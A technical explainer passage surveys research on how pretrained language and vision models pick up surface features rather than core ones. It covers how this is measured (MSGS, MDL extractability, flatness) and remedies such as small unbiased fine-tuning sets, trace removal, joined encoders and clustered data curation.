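| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No | 1 |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes | 0 |

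Both rules fit the training sentences, but they give opposite answers on the test sentences. Every sentence contains an "-ing" verb, so spotting one doesn't help. The main verb comes first in these training sentences and last in the test sentences, so a rule about the first verb would also fail.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on each feature separately, with data that only that feature fits. If the model can't learn a feature on its own, drop the tasks that involve it.
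2. Fine-tune a fresh copy on the ambiguous training sentences.
3. Test it on sentences where the rules conflict, and calculate the Matthews correlation between its predictions and the linguistic labels. A score of 1 means that it always follows the linguistic rule, and −1 that it always follows the surface rule. When the labels are balanced and errors are equally common on both, the score is $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the accuracy, so a model that follows the linguistic rule a quarter of the time scores −0.5.
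4. Repeat with 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of the training sentences replaced by ones where the rules conflict. A model that needs fewer of these to switch to the linguistic rule has a weaker surface preference.

Warstadt and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa, a masked language model similar to BERT. They pretrained 12 versions from scratch, three on each of four amounts of text, and added the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words. Most versions learned most of the features in step 1, even with little pretraining. The exceptions were recognising adjectives and one syntactic construction, which required about 100 million words of pretraining text.

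Preference took much longer to develop. With purely ambiguous training data, all the versions with up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base followed the linguistic rule with some regularity, and it still often followed the surface one. Step 4 shows a more gradual change:

| Pretraining text | Share of conflicting examples at which the linguistic rule takes over |
|---|---|
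| 1 million words | More than 1%, if at all |
| 10 million and 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Already under way at 0% |

These figures describe models from 2020, and 30 billion words isn't an exact threshold, because none of the models trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words and only RoBERTa-base trained on 30 billion. RoBERTa-base also trained on news and web text, while the smaller versions had only Wikipedia and self-published books, so the variety of its text may have helped as well as the amount.

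The strength of the preference also depended on the surface feature. Models strongly favoured a rule based on title case (Every Word Capitalised) but mostly ignored sentence length. When the surface feature was the presence of "the", RoBERTa-base usually applied the linguistic rule even without any conflicting examples in training.

The test is still useful for small models. *Mini Minds* (2023) reports results on 11 MSGS tasks from a competition for such models. Nearly all scores on the single-feature tasks were above 0.9, but scores on the ambiguous tasks were lower, so a practitioner who ran only the single-feature tasks would have missed the problem.

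### Predicting how many counterexamples a model needs

Lovering and colleagues tried to predict how much conflicting evidence a model needs from how easily it can extract each feature. They measured ease of extraction by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the sentences. One trains a classifier on a first block of labels, uses its predictions to encode the next block, retrains on both blocks, and so on. If the classifier learns the feature quickly, its predictions soon become accurate and the remaining labels take few bits. The relative extractability of the core feature $t$ and the surface feature $s$ is

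$$\frac{\text{MDL}(s)}{\text{MDL}(t)}.$$

A ratio well below 1 means the core feature is much harder to extract. Unlike with a linear probe, all the model's weights can change while it learns the feature. The ratio therefore measures how easily the model can learn a feature through fine-tuning, which is what matters if the model will be fine-tuned next.

The first experiments used small networks trained from scratch on strings of ten numbers, where the surface feature was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.25, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contained a 2 without a 1. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers match, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted that cue.

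The main experiment fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, with 20 pairs of core and surface features. In one pair, the core feature was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the surface feature was that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, and changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the surface feature. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of such counterexamples that brought the model to a nearly perfect score.

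The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the surface feature, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier to extract, models used it even when the training data contained no counterexamples.

This could explain the RoBERTa results. More pretraining may make linguistic features easier to extract, so that less evidence is enough to make the model use them during fine-tuning. But Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown that extractability causes the preference. Their sentences also came from simple grammars with one known surface feature, whereas a real dataset may have many. The ratio is probably most useful for ranking known surface features by how many counterexamples each will need.

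### When masking makes a model less reliant on a word

There is also evidence that word prediction reduces reliance on some surface features. Chiang (2023), in *On a Benefit of Masked Language Model Pretraining*, divides a sentence into a word $X_1$ that tends to accompany the label $Y$, and the word's context $X_2$. In a hate-speech dataset, for instance, $X_1$ might be "gay", which appears in many hateful posts but doesn't make a post hateful. The argument assumes that the context alone determines the label:

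1. Masked-word prediction trains the model to estimate $\Pi = P(X_1 \mid X_2)$, the probability of the word given its context.
2. If the estimate is perfect, $\Pi$ captures everything the context and the word reveal about each other. Since the context determines the label, the word adds no information about the label once $\Pi$ is known. It follows that $I(\Pi; Y) \ge I(X_1; Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information.
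3. Learning the label from $\Pi$ is also easy. Chiang constructs a learning method whose error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ labelled examples, the same rate as for learning from the word itself.
4. Simplicity bias then no longer favours the word. A model that relies on $\Pi$ is relying on the context.

For example, suppose the word always matches the label in 80% of contexts and is random in the rest, so it matches 90% of the time overall. The word carries 0.53 bits about the label. $\Pi$ carries 0.8 bits, because it also identifies the contexts in which the word is random.

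Step 4 is a conjecture, since no theorem shows that gradient descent will favor $\Pi$ over the word. Chiang first tested it on small linear networks with 500 possible contexts and a word that matched the label 96% of the time. A two-layer network needed 1,953 steps to reach perfect accuracy without pretraining and 857 with it. When the word was useless for predicting the label, pretraining made almost no difference (392 and 407 steps).

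The more realistic tests used BERT-sized networks, pretrained on each task's own training text. One task was to find names of people, places and organisations. The surface feature in this task is the name itself, so the test data used names from another dataset. The other task was to detect hate speech, and every hateful post in the training data mentioned a minority identity. The last column of the table shows how often the model wrongly flagged harmless posts with such a mention.

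| Pretraining | Familiar names, F1 | New names, F1 | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 38.7 | 46.3% |
| Standard masking | 74.2 | 56.5 | 25.1% |
| Some random words never hidden | 72.7 | 56.5 | 25.7% |
| Surface words never hidden | 72.9 | 53.2 | 32.5% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison, because in both the same number of words is hidden on average. Hiding the surface words reduced false alarms by 6.8 points and raised the score on new names by 3.3 points, which is about a third of pretraining's total benefit for hate speech detection and about a fifth for names. The mechanism therefore seems real, but most of the benefit came from something else the model learned in pretraining.

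The assumption that context determines the label is reasonable for an identity term in a post, but it fails for a word like "not", which changes the post's meaning. Chiang also proves a version that only requires the word and its context to be independent given the label. Suppose the word appears in 80% of hateful posts and 20% of others. The label's probability can then be calculated exactly from the word's probability. If a context makes the word 65% likely, the post is hateful with probability 75%, because $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.65$.

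Neither version covers surface features spread over many words. Hiding one word of a title leaves the others capitalized, and hiding one word of a sentence pair leaves most of the overlap. This fits RoBERTa-base's tendency to overlook "the" but not title case, though it doesn't explain why the models ignored sentence length. Even for single words, the guarantee is incomplete, because the model also learns to predict every other word in the sentence and may use the surface word to do so. The experiments didn't cover next-word models.

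### Models with the same loss can differ downstream

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found three situations in which models with nearly equal loss performed differently. They used artificial languages as well as real text because in an artificial language they could calculate the true probability of every hidden word, and therefore the lowest possible loss.

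In the first situation, training continued after the loss had stopped falling, which raised linear-probe accuracy by 1.6 points on one artificial language and 4.0 on another.

The second was model size. On a language generated by a probabilistic grammar, models with 9 million or more parameters all had nearly the same loss, but accuracy on one task rose from 40.4% to 50.5% as the models grew.

The third was the training method. On the same language, an ordinary model had a loss of 3.204 and identified one kind of grammatical symbol with 89.9% accuracy. A model trained with an extra objective designed to harm transfer had a loss of 3.206 and an accuracy of 83.1%. A hypothetical lookup table, whose representation is the list of true word probabilities, had the lowest possible loss (3.196) and the lowest accuracy (71.2%).

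The lookup table also limits Chiang's argument. Perfect word probabilities can work better for classification than one misleading word but worse than an ordinary model's internal features.

Liu, Xie and colleagues connect these differences to the flatness of the loss around the trained weights. They measure it by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. When the trace is small, small random changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. For models trained on a collection of novels, the results were:

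| Training | Pretraining loss | QNLI accuracy | RTE accuracy | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout and weight decay | 1.85 | 84.4 | 62.9 | 24.6 |
| Without either | 1.85 | 83.0 | 60.2 | 34.9 |
| Without either, but with a penalty on sharpness | 1.89 | 84.4 | 62.5 | 22.2 |

QNLI tests whether a sentence answers a question, and RTE tests whether one sentence follows from another. Removing dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting, left the loss unchanged but lowered accuracy. Adding an explicit preference for flat solutions recovered most of that accuracy, even though the loss got slightly worse. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation that flatness improves accuracy, but the flattest model wasn't the most accurate on RTE.

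Stochastic gradient descent also tends to find flat solutions by itself. Most gaps can take several different words, so even a perfect model has a loss above zero and its gradients stay noisy. Liu, Xie and colleagues prove that, once training reaches the minimum loss, this noise moves the weights towards solutions with the same loss but a smaller trace. The proof requires very small steps and a network whose minimum-loss solutions form a smooth, connected set.

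Another of their theorems shows why a flat solution might transfer better. In a language of matching brackets, a model can restore a missing bracket by counting the left and right brackets with two neurons, or by combining many random features whose contributions partly cancel. Both have zero pretraining loss, but the flattest solution avoids the cancellation. With $n$ labelled examples, it learns to count brackets in new strings with probability at least $1 - 2^{-n}$, though this guarantee does not extend to real language.

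Loss is still a sensible way to reject a clearly worse model. But when two candidates' losses differ by only a few thousandths, as the ordinary and adversarial models' did, a small set of downstream probes will be far more informative. Flatness is a useful additional measurement for comparing checkpoints of one architecture. It is harder to compare across model sizes, because the trace depends on how the network's weights are arranged. None of these experiments measured worst-group accuracy or tested surface rules directly, so a flat model could still rely on title case over grammar.

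### Grammatical templates in larger models

Pretraining on far more text hasn't removed the problem. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo-2, a family of open models pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a hundred times as much text as was used for RoBERTa-base. The surface feature was a prompt's grammatical template, meaning its sequence of parts of speech.

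They fine-tuned the models on 21,606 examples about pairs such as Paris and France, and gave each subject area its own template. The prompts stated only that the two things were related, so the wording didn't reveal the area. They then tested the models with altered prompts. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the instruction-tuned versions.

| Test prompt | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
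|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| Same meaning, new sentence structure | 53 | 75 | 84 |
| Template from another subject area | 42 | 51 | 40 |
| Original template filled with random words | 24 | 22 | 13 |

Larger models were much more robust to rewording, but not to a template borrowed from another area. The second row matters because any unfamiliar prompt lowers accuracy somewhat. A misleading template lowered the largest model's accuracy by another 44 points, compared with 11 for the smallest model.

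Shaib and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that still answers "France" when asked the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". Such answers were uncommon in the controlled experiment (last row). Replacing key words with antonyms had almost no effect (90 to 93%), but "France" may be a reasonable guess when a garbled prompt mentions Paris, so the drop with borrowed templates is stronger evidence.

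They also tested existing models on prompts from FlanV2, a public set of instructions. When they replaced words with synonyms in a sentiment task, GPT-4o scored 69% on templates they classed as familiar and 36% on the others. OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters scored 85% and 48%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

These gaps are harder to interpret. Shaib and colleagues classed a template as familiar for a given input if the model answered that input correctly in the template's original wording. A model that gets a prompt wrong in its original wording will probably also get it wrong with synonyms, so the method would produce a gap for any model sensitive to phrasing. They also couldn't confirm that GPT-4o or Llama 4 had trained on FlanV2, and they didn't test reasoning models. The fine-tuning experiment shows that heavily pretrained models can learn a surface rule from biased data,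 but the results for GPT-4o are only suggestive.

### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

In some domains, the core feature is a hidden state or law that generates the sequence. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

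To test whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The true force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. In five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all wrong. One depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The same search recovered the correct law every time from a model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

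Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move about 90% of the time or more. They then fine-tuned these models on small artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the board, and scored how well the models' predictions distinguished different boards (1 is perfect). Pretraining lowered this score from 0.84 to 0.62 for a transformer, and also lowered it for the four other architectures.

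The models tended to treat two boards as the same when both allowed the same next moves. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often produced boards with some pieces wrong but the right set of legal moves. This is expected from the loss, since tracking a difference between boards that doesn't affect the next move doesn't help predict that move. The model can work out the difference later from the full list of moves if it becomes relevant.

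*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure on orbits to design choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions started out unrelated. After the model had trained on 20 billion tokens, a linear probe still recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, which makes distances hard to calculate. In a simpler test with sine waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Widening the vectors from 32 to 768 numbers didn't help.

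They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. What the model represented then depended on how many past positions it received:

| Past positions available | Force, $R^2$ of linear probe | Shape of the ellipse, $R^2$ of linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model could fit an ellipse to a long history of positions and continue it, as Kepler did. When it had only two positions, it had to use something closer to Newton's method, which calculates the next position from the current motion.

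This test was easier than the original one. The sun's pull was the same in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The test also used a linear probe, which can show that the force is decodable from the model's activations but not that the model would apply it to a new task. The researchers also knew in advance that Newton's law needs only two past positions. Someone studying an unknown system wouldn't know this, and if they chose the model with the lowest prediction error, they would pick a longer history, because the models with longer histories predicted the orbits more accurately.

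## Changing the pretraining data

A dataset can turn a surface feature into a useful predictor. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of football and property photographs, and photographers used a long lens for half of the football pictures but only a tenth of the property ones. A model that recognises only the lens can assign a long-lens picture an 83% probability of being football, and its average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.59. If photographers had used long lenses equally often for both subjects, recognising the lens would leave the loss at 0.69.

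The remedies below are ordered roughly by the resources they require, from least to most: fine-tuning on a small dataset, correcting the finished encoder, changing the augmentations, doing several shorter pretraining runs, and rebuilding the dataset.

### Camera traces in ImageNet and LAION

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied surface features that people can hardly see. JPEG compression, resizing and the camera itself all leave faint traces in an image's pixels. To find out whether these traces go with content, they used Cramér's V, a measure of association between two sets of categories:

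$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\,c-1)}},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts depart from independence, $n$ is the number of images, and $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of categories. It runs from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible one.

The association between JPEG settings and class (V) was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in the 22,000-class version. Even if settings and classes were unrelated, V would average about 0.028 in the standard version, which has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million images, and about 0.039 in the larger one. The larger version still has the stronger association after allowing for this. Encoders trained on it represented the traces more strongly, and the traces interfered more with recognition. But it also has about ten times as many images, so this comparison alone can't show that the stronger association caused these differences.

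Stojnić and colleagues ran a more convincing, controlled experiment. They randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class, then recompressed every photograph with its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise, which makes V roughly equal to $p$. Even at $p = 100\%$, knowing the setting only narrows the 1,000 classes to about 45. They then trained a ResNet-50 with labels at each value of $p$.

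As the correlation rose, a linear probe identified the JPEG setting more accurately. Object recognition accuracy on the unaltered test set hardly changed at first, then fell substantially, but it rose on a test set recompressed in the same way as the training set. Someone who held out part of a biased dataset for testing would therefore see an improvement while the network was getting worse at recognising objects.

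The network also became more sensitive to traces that nobody had manipulated, such as resizing and camera make. The early layers of every network encoded the JPEG setting. In the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, this information faded in the deeper layers, while in one trained with a strong correlation it kept growing. So the correlation seems to determine whether a network discards a trace it has already extracted.

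For captions, the researchers used LAION, a collection of web images with their accompanying text. About 40 million of its images carry camera records, and clustering the captions gave 6,238 topics. Football pictures did tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They built three subsets of 6.4 million images each and trained encoders on them with the CLIP loss:

| Subset | How they chose the images | V between topic and camera settings |
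|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of settings | 0.396 |
| Baseline | At random | 0.255 |
| Weaker | Equal numbers of each topic within each combination | 0.166 |

The stronger subset gave the lowest accuracy at recognising content and the most interference from camera type, while the weaker one gave the highest accuracy and usually the least interference. Probe accuracy at identifying the camera settings followed no clear pattern. Choosing images this way also changes how common each topic is, though the topics common in one subset were generally common in the others.

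All of these controlled experiments used labels or captions, so applying their results to label-free pretraining is an inference that needs some care. A joint-embedding loss can reward encoding a trace that has no correlation with content. Two crops of one photograph share the same compression and camera traces whatever the photograph shows, so the traces help to match them, much as random bits did in the contrastive experiments. The loss could therefore still reward encoding these traces after their correlation with content in an unlabelled dataset was weakened.

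DINO-type encoders are sensitive to these traces, but less so than encoders trained with labels or captions. Stojnić and colleagues attribute this difference to the absence of semantic targets. DINOv2 also trains with colour jitter, blur and greyscale, which reduce sensitivity by themselves, so its low sensitivity may be due as much to these augmentations as to the objective.

### A small fine-tuning set without the correlation

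It is tempting to hope that a better-pretrained encoder will simply ignore a bias in the downstream training data. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, give a reason to doubt this. They analyse logistic regression, trained by gradient descent from initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$ on inputs that lie in a subspace $W$. The final weights are

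$$\hat{w} = w^* + \text{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}},$$

where $w^*$ depends only on the fine-tuning data, and the second term is the part of the initial weights at right angles to every training input. Each gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so descent can't change that part.

Pretraining can help a model extrapolate beyond its fine-tuning data, but it can't correct a bias within that data. If every fine-tuning photograph was taken by day, the weights on features that appear only at night keep their pretrained values, so good pretraining can help with night photographs. But if the fine-tuning set includes both indoor and outdoor photographs, with most of the cats indoors, the weight on the setting ends up the same whatever its pretrained value.

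The theorem assumes fixed features, training to convergence, and data that no linear classifier separates perfectly. In practice, fine-tuning often stops before convergence. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with a low learning rate or for few passes over the data, it kept some of its original robustness but was less accurate.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theorem. They plotted accuracy on an altered test set against accuracy on the usual one for networks trained from scratch, then measured how far pretrained networks rose above that trend, which is called effective robustness. Some pretrained networks had high effective robustness on sketches of ImageNet classes, which look unlike the training photographs. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set that closely resembles the original, the best of 55 pretrained networks rose only 1.8 percentage points above the trend.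 The largest of the 55 had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion captioned images.

In a more direct test, half of the training images had a colour tint specific to their class, and the other half had a random tint. Pretraining gave almost no effective robustness when the tint stopped matching the class, but a substantial amount when the training images had no tint and the test images did. Pretraining did give some robustness to mismatched tints in one case, when 90% of the training images had their class's tint, perhaps because pretrained networks could learn more from the few counterexamples.

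Larger DINOv2 encoders did better on Waterbirds, even with biased probes, which seems to conflict with this. But those encoders stayed frozen, and Waterbirds has so few counterexamples that it is more like the exception. Effective robustness also excludes any gain that comes with higher ordinary accuracy. The safer reading is that pretraining won't reliably remove a bias from full fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on a very small unbiased set can make a model more robust than fine-tuning on a large biased one. In CelebA, 24% of women are blond but only 2% of men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 photographs of women and used an image editor to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, changing only the hair. Hair colour was then the only systematic difference between the two classes. A CLIP encoder fine-tuned on these 64 images had high accuracy and high effective robustness, while the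 same encoder fine-tuned on the whole CelebA training set, about 160,000 faces, had very little effective robustness.

The small set contained no men, so the encoder had to extrapolate to them, and it did so better than networks trained from scratch. Edited images also made those networks more robust, but the networks needed many more such images to reach similar accuracy. Choosing equal numbers of blond and non-blond women also worked, though less well than editing.

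The approach needs more than sixty-four labelled images, because the researchers tuned the training settings by class-balanced accuracy, and measuring that requires more labelled faces. It also requires someone to know what to hold constant, and tumours are harder to edit than hair.

Combining remedies is sensible. On satellite images from later years, where some regions are also under-represented, pretraining and last-layer retraining corrected largely different mistakes, and using both corrected most of the mistakes that either corrected alone.

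Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't always remove a bias from pretraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an encoder pretrained on ImageNet that stayed highly sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis-ball class.

### Removing a known trace

When the encoder itself carries the unwanted feature, one can correct its output without retraining it. Stojnić and colleagues add a linear layer $f$ on top of the frozen encoder and train it against a linear classifier $h$:

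1. Recompress ImageNet images with different JPEG settings, which provides the labels for free.
2. Train $h$ to identify the setting from $f$'s output.
3. Train $f$ to make $h$'s predictions uninformative and to push apart images that share a setting, while keeping each vector close to the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times.

The other correction is to add colour jitter, blur and greyscale conversion to the augmentations, which takes a new training run but no new data. The table shows both corrections for a ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels. Interference is the difference in nearest-neighbour accuracy, in percentage points, between two tests. In one, the images processed the same way as the test image are from the right class, and in the other they are from the wrong classes.

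| Correction | JPEG setting identified | Resizing identified | Interference from JPEG | Interference from resizing | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 63.4% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 78.2% |
| Augmentations | 30.7% | 53.1% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 77.3% |
| Linear layer | 31.2% | 56.1% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 76.5% |

Together they nearly eliminate the interference, although a probe can still identify the JPEG setting more often than the 17% expected from guessing. The linear layer learned only from JPEG settings, but it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and to the camera. On CLIP, SigLIP and other released encoders, it maintained or slightly improved recognition. On this ResNet, each correction lowered accuracy by about a point, so the abstract's claim that performance does not suffer is slightly overstated.

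The added augmentations raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0% and on paintings, cartoons and other renditions from 34.5% to 37.7%. These gains may not come from removing camera traces, since a network trained on greyscale images should cope better with sketches anyway. This alternative explanation doesn't apply to the linear layer, which helped most on the encoders that were initially most sensitive but sometimes hurt DINOv2. It is therefore worth measuring an encoder's sensitivity before applying the layer.

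Training on generated images doesn't remove the problem. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG settings. It was about as sensitive to processing traces as a network trained on real photographs, perhaps because the generator reproduces traces from its own training data. However, networks trained with strong JPEG correlations were better at distinguishing generated images from real ones, so the traces are worth keeping in the training data for a detector of generated images.

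### Combining several shorter pretraining runs

All the remedies so far require a named surface feature. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, address features that an encoder loses without anyone knowing. They use a small example to show why pretraining on a mixture of tasks can fail to preserve what each task needs, even with unlimited data and the downstream task in the mixture.

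An encoder can compute two features, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$. There are four tasks, and each puts half of its examples at one point and a quarter at each of two others:

| Task | Half of the examples | The other examples | Feature needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(+1, 0)$, positive | $(0, \pm 1)$, negative | $\varphi_1$ |
| 2 | $(-1, 0)$, positive | $(0, \pm 1)$, negative | $\varphi_1$ |
| 3 | $(0, +1)$, negative | $(\pm 1, 0)$, positive | $\varphi_2$ |
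| 4 | $(0, -1)$, negative | $(\pm 1, 0)$, positive | $\varphi_2$ |

The mixture has positives at $(\pm 1, 0)$ and negatives at $(0, \pm 1)$, which no straight line can separate. The best linear classifier misclassifies the point with the fewest examples and gets the other three right, which requires only one feature. An encoder that keeps only what reduces the training error will drop the other feature. If it keeps $\varphi_1$, a probe reaches 100% on tasks 1 and 2 but at most 75% on tasks 3 and 4.

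Small changes in the data mixture determine which feature the encoder keeps. It keeps $\varphi_1$ if the four tasks make up 28%, 22%, 25% and 25% of the data, but $\varphi_2$ if they make up 25%, 25%, 28% and 22%. Adding more data in the same proportions would not change which feature it keeps.

The example depends on a linear classifier and on training that never reaches zero error. It also assumes sparsity, meaning that the network discards features that don't help. Yang and colleagues argue that large gradient steps and weight decay push real networks toward sparsity, but their evidence comes mainly from other people's results. One of these is the two-halves experiment described earlier, where last-layer retraining recovered a core feature despite a digit that predicted the label correctly 99% of the time. The recovery was incomplete, with accuracy of 81% for photographs of cars and trucks,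 against 90% for a network trained on balanced data from the start, and 94% against 97% for clothing.

Another example comes from genetics, where networks trained directly on each task averaged 0.761 on a benchmark, compared with 0.725 for the best pretrained model. This is weaker evidence, because the direct method also tuned the network's design to each task.

Their remedy is to train several networks that differ only in their random seed and to join their output vectors. With labelled pretraining on ImageNet, linear probes gave these accuracies in per cent:

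| Encoder | Pretraining steps | ImageNet | Species (iNaturalist) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 450,000 | 78.4 | 33.7 | 71.0 |
| Two joined | 2 × 200,000 | 78.5 | 40.4 | 74.2 |
| Four joined | 4 × 100,000 | 78.3 | 42.9 | 76.8 |
| Five joined | 5 × 80,000 | 77.8 | 46.2 | 77.1 |

Five short runs scored 12.5 points higher on species than one long run, with less total pretraining, and 0.6 points lower on ImageNet. Evaluating only on ImageNet would therefore have missed the benefit.

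The joined encoder is five times as large, which could explain part of the gain. Yang and colleagues reproduce an earlier comparison that controls for the number of parameters. Four fully trained ResNet-50s joined together scored 46.6% on species, while a single wider network with the same number of parameters scored 37.3%, slightly below one ordinary ResNet-50. However, the wider network had a shorter output vector than the four together. Shorter training might also help by itself, and the table can't rule this out because it has no result for one network trained alone for 80,000 steps.

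These experiments used labels, but Yang and colleagues also show earlier results in which joining encoders helped self-supervised models with 100 million to a billion parameters. Joining may therefore also explain some of the smaller gains from multistage contrastive training.

The saving applies only to pretraining. Five encoders take five times as long to process each image and produce a vector five times as long, which matters for a search index or a phone. Different seeds help only if the runs lose different features. If a surface feature is so easy to learn that every run suppresses the same core feature, joining the runs won't recover it.

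### The hidden preference for equal-sized clusters

Rare content poses a separate problem for joint-embedding methods. Most of these methods prevent collapse by spreading the representations out. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero et al., 2022) shows that this favours features that divide the data into groups of similar size.

The preference is easiest to see in Masked Siamese Networks (MSN), a method that assigns each view to a set of learned clusters. Its loss is

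$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n^+, p_n) - \lambda H(\bar{p}).$$

The first term is a cross-entropy that makes the cluster assignments $p_n$ and $p_n^+$ of two views agree. The second favors high entropy in $\bar{p}$, the average assignment over the batch. With two clusters, a feature that splits the batch evenly gives an entropy of 0.69, and one that splits it 90 to 10 gives 0.33. The loss therefore favors a feature such as brightness, which can split the images evenly, over one that marks out a rare species. Assran and colleagues prove similar results for VICReg with its usual settings and, under further assumptions, for SimCLR.

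To test the effect, they pretrained on ImageNet with batches containing either 960 classes or only a few (eight for SimCLR, two for MSN and VICReg). Every image appeared equally often overall, so only the grouping differed. The table shows how many percentage points downstream performance changed when batches contained few classes instead of many.

| Method | ImageNet | Species | CIFAR-100 | Counting objects | Distance in rendered scenes |
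|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | −11.2 | −8.0 | −10.2 | −4.3 | +0.9 |
| MSN | −17.7 | −15.1 | −13.2 | −6.4 | +1.9 |
| VICReg | −17.7 | −17.3 | −12.0 | −3.0 | +0.7 |
| data2vec | −0.8 | +0.3 | −1.6 | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| MAE | −0.1 | +1.4 | +2.5 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

When a batch contains only two classes, the encoder can't form many equal-sized clusters by class alone, so it has to divide the images by pose, texture or shape. MAE and data2vec (a latent-prediction method) were almost unaffected, and neither uses batch statistics to prevent collapse. Two classes per batch is extreme, but a data loader that reads one hospital, video or folder at a time can accidentally produce something close to it. Shuffling the data thoroughly avoids this and takes almost no extra work.

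One can also change the preference itself. Assran and colleagues replaced MSN's entropy term with a penalty for departing from a chosen distribution of cluster sizes. On iNaturalist, where some species are far more common than others, using the true class frequencies as the target raised species accuracy from 29.1% to 32.1%. A generic long-tailed distribution, which requires no labels, raised it to 30.1%.

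When they pretrained on ImageNet, whose classes are nearly equal in size, the same generic distribution lowered species accuracy from 41.9% to 22.0% and CIFAR-100 accuracy from 81.7% to 63.8%. These drops of almost twenty points are much larger than the gains of one to three points from a good guess about cluster sizes. It is therefore safer to change the data to suit the loss function unless one has a fairly good idea of how the content is distributed.

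### Curating a large pool by clustering

The need for curation was clear early on. Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord (2021), in *Divide and Contrast*, found a large difference in quality between contrastive encoders trained on ImageNet and on less curated images. Curation by hand doesn't scale to billions of images, so Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, automated it:

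1. Turn every image into a vector with an existing encoder.
2. Group the vectors with k-means, which assigns each to the nearest of $k$ centres.
3. Cluster the centres themselves, and repeat for several levels. Ordinary k-means gives common content many centres, and reclustering them evens this out.
4. Sample from the top level down, taking similar numbers from each cluster.

*MarineSet*, a 2026 collection of underwater sound recordings, uses the same method, and its description (*MarineSet*, 2026) gives the sampling rule. To choose $N$ examples from clusters of sizes $s_j$, find the whole number $n$ that minimises

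$$\left|N - \sum_j \min(n, s_j)\right|,$$

and take at most $n$ from each cluster. Suppose that three clusters contain 1,000, 100 and 10 images. For a target of 150, $n$ is 70, and the sample contains 70, 70 and 10. The largest cluster's share falls from 90% to 47%. For a target of 300, $n$ is 190 and the largest cluster's share is 63%. A larger sample is less balanced because the small clusters run out.

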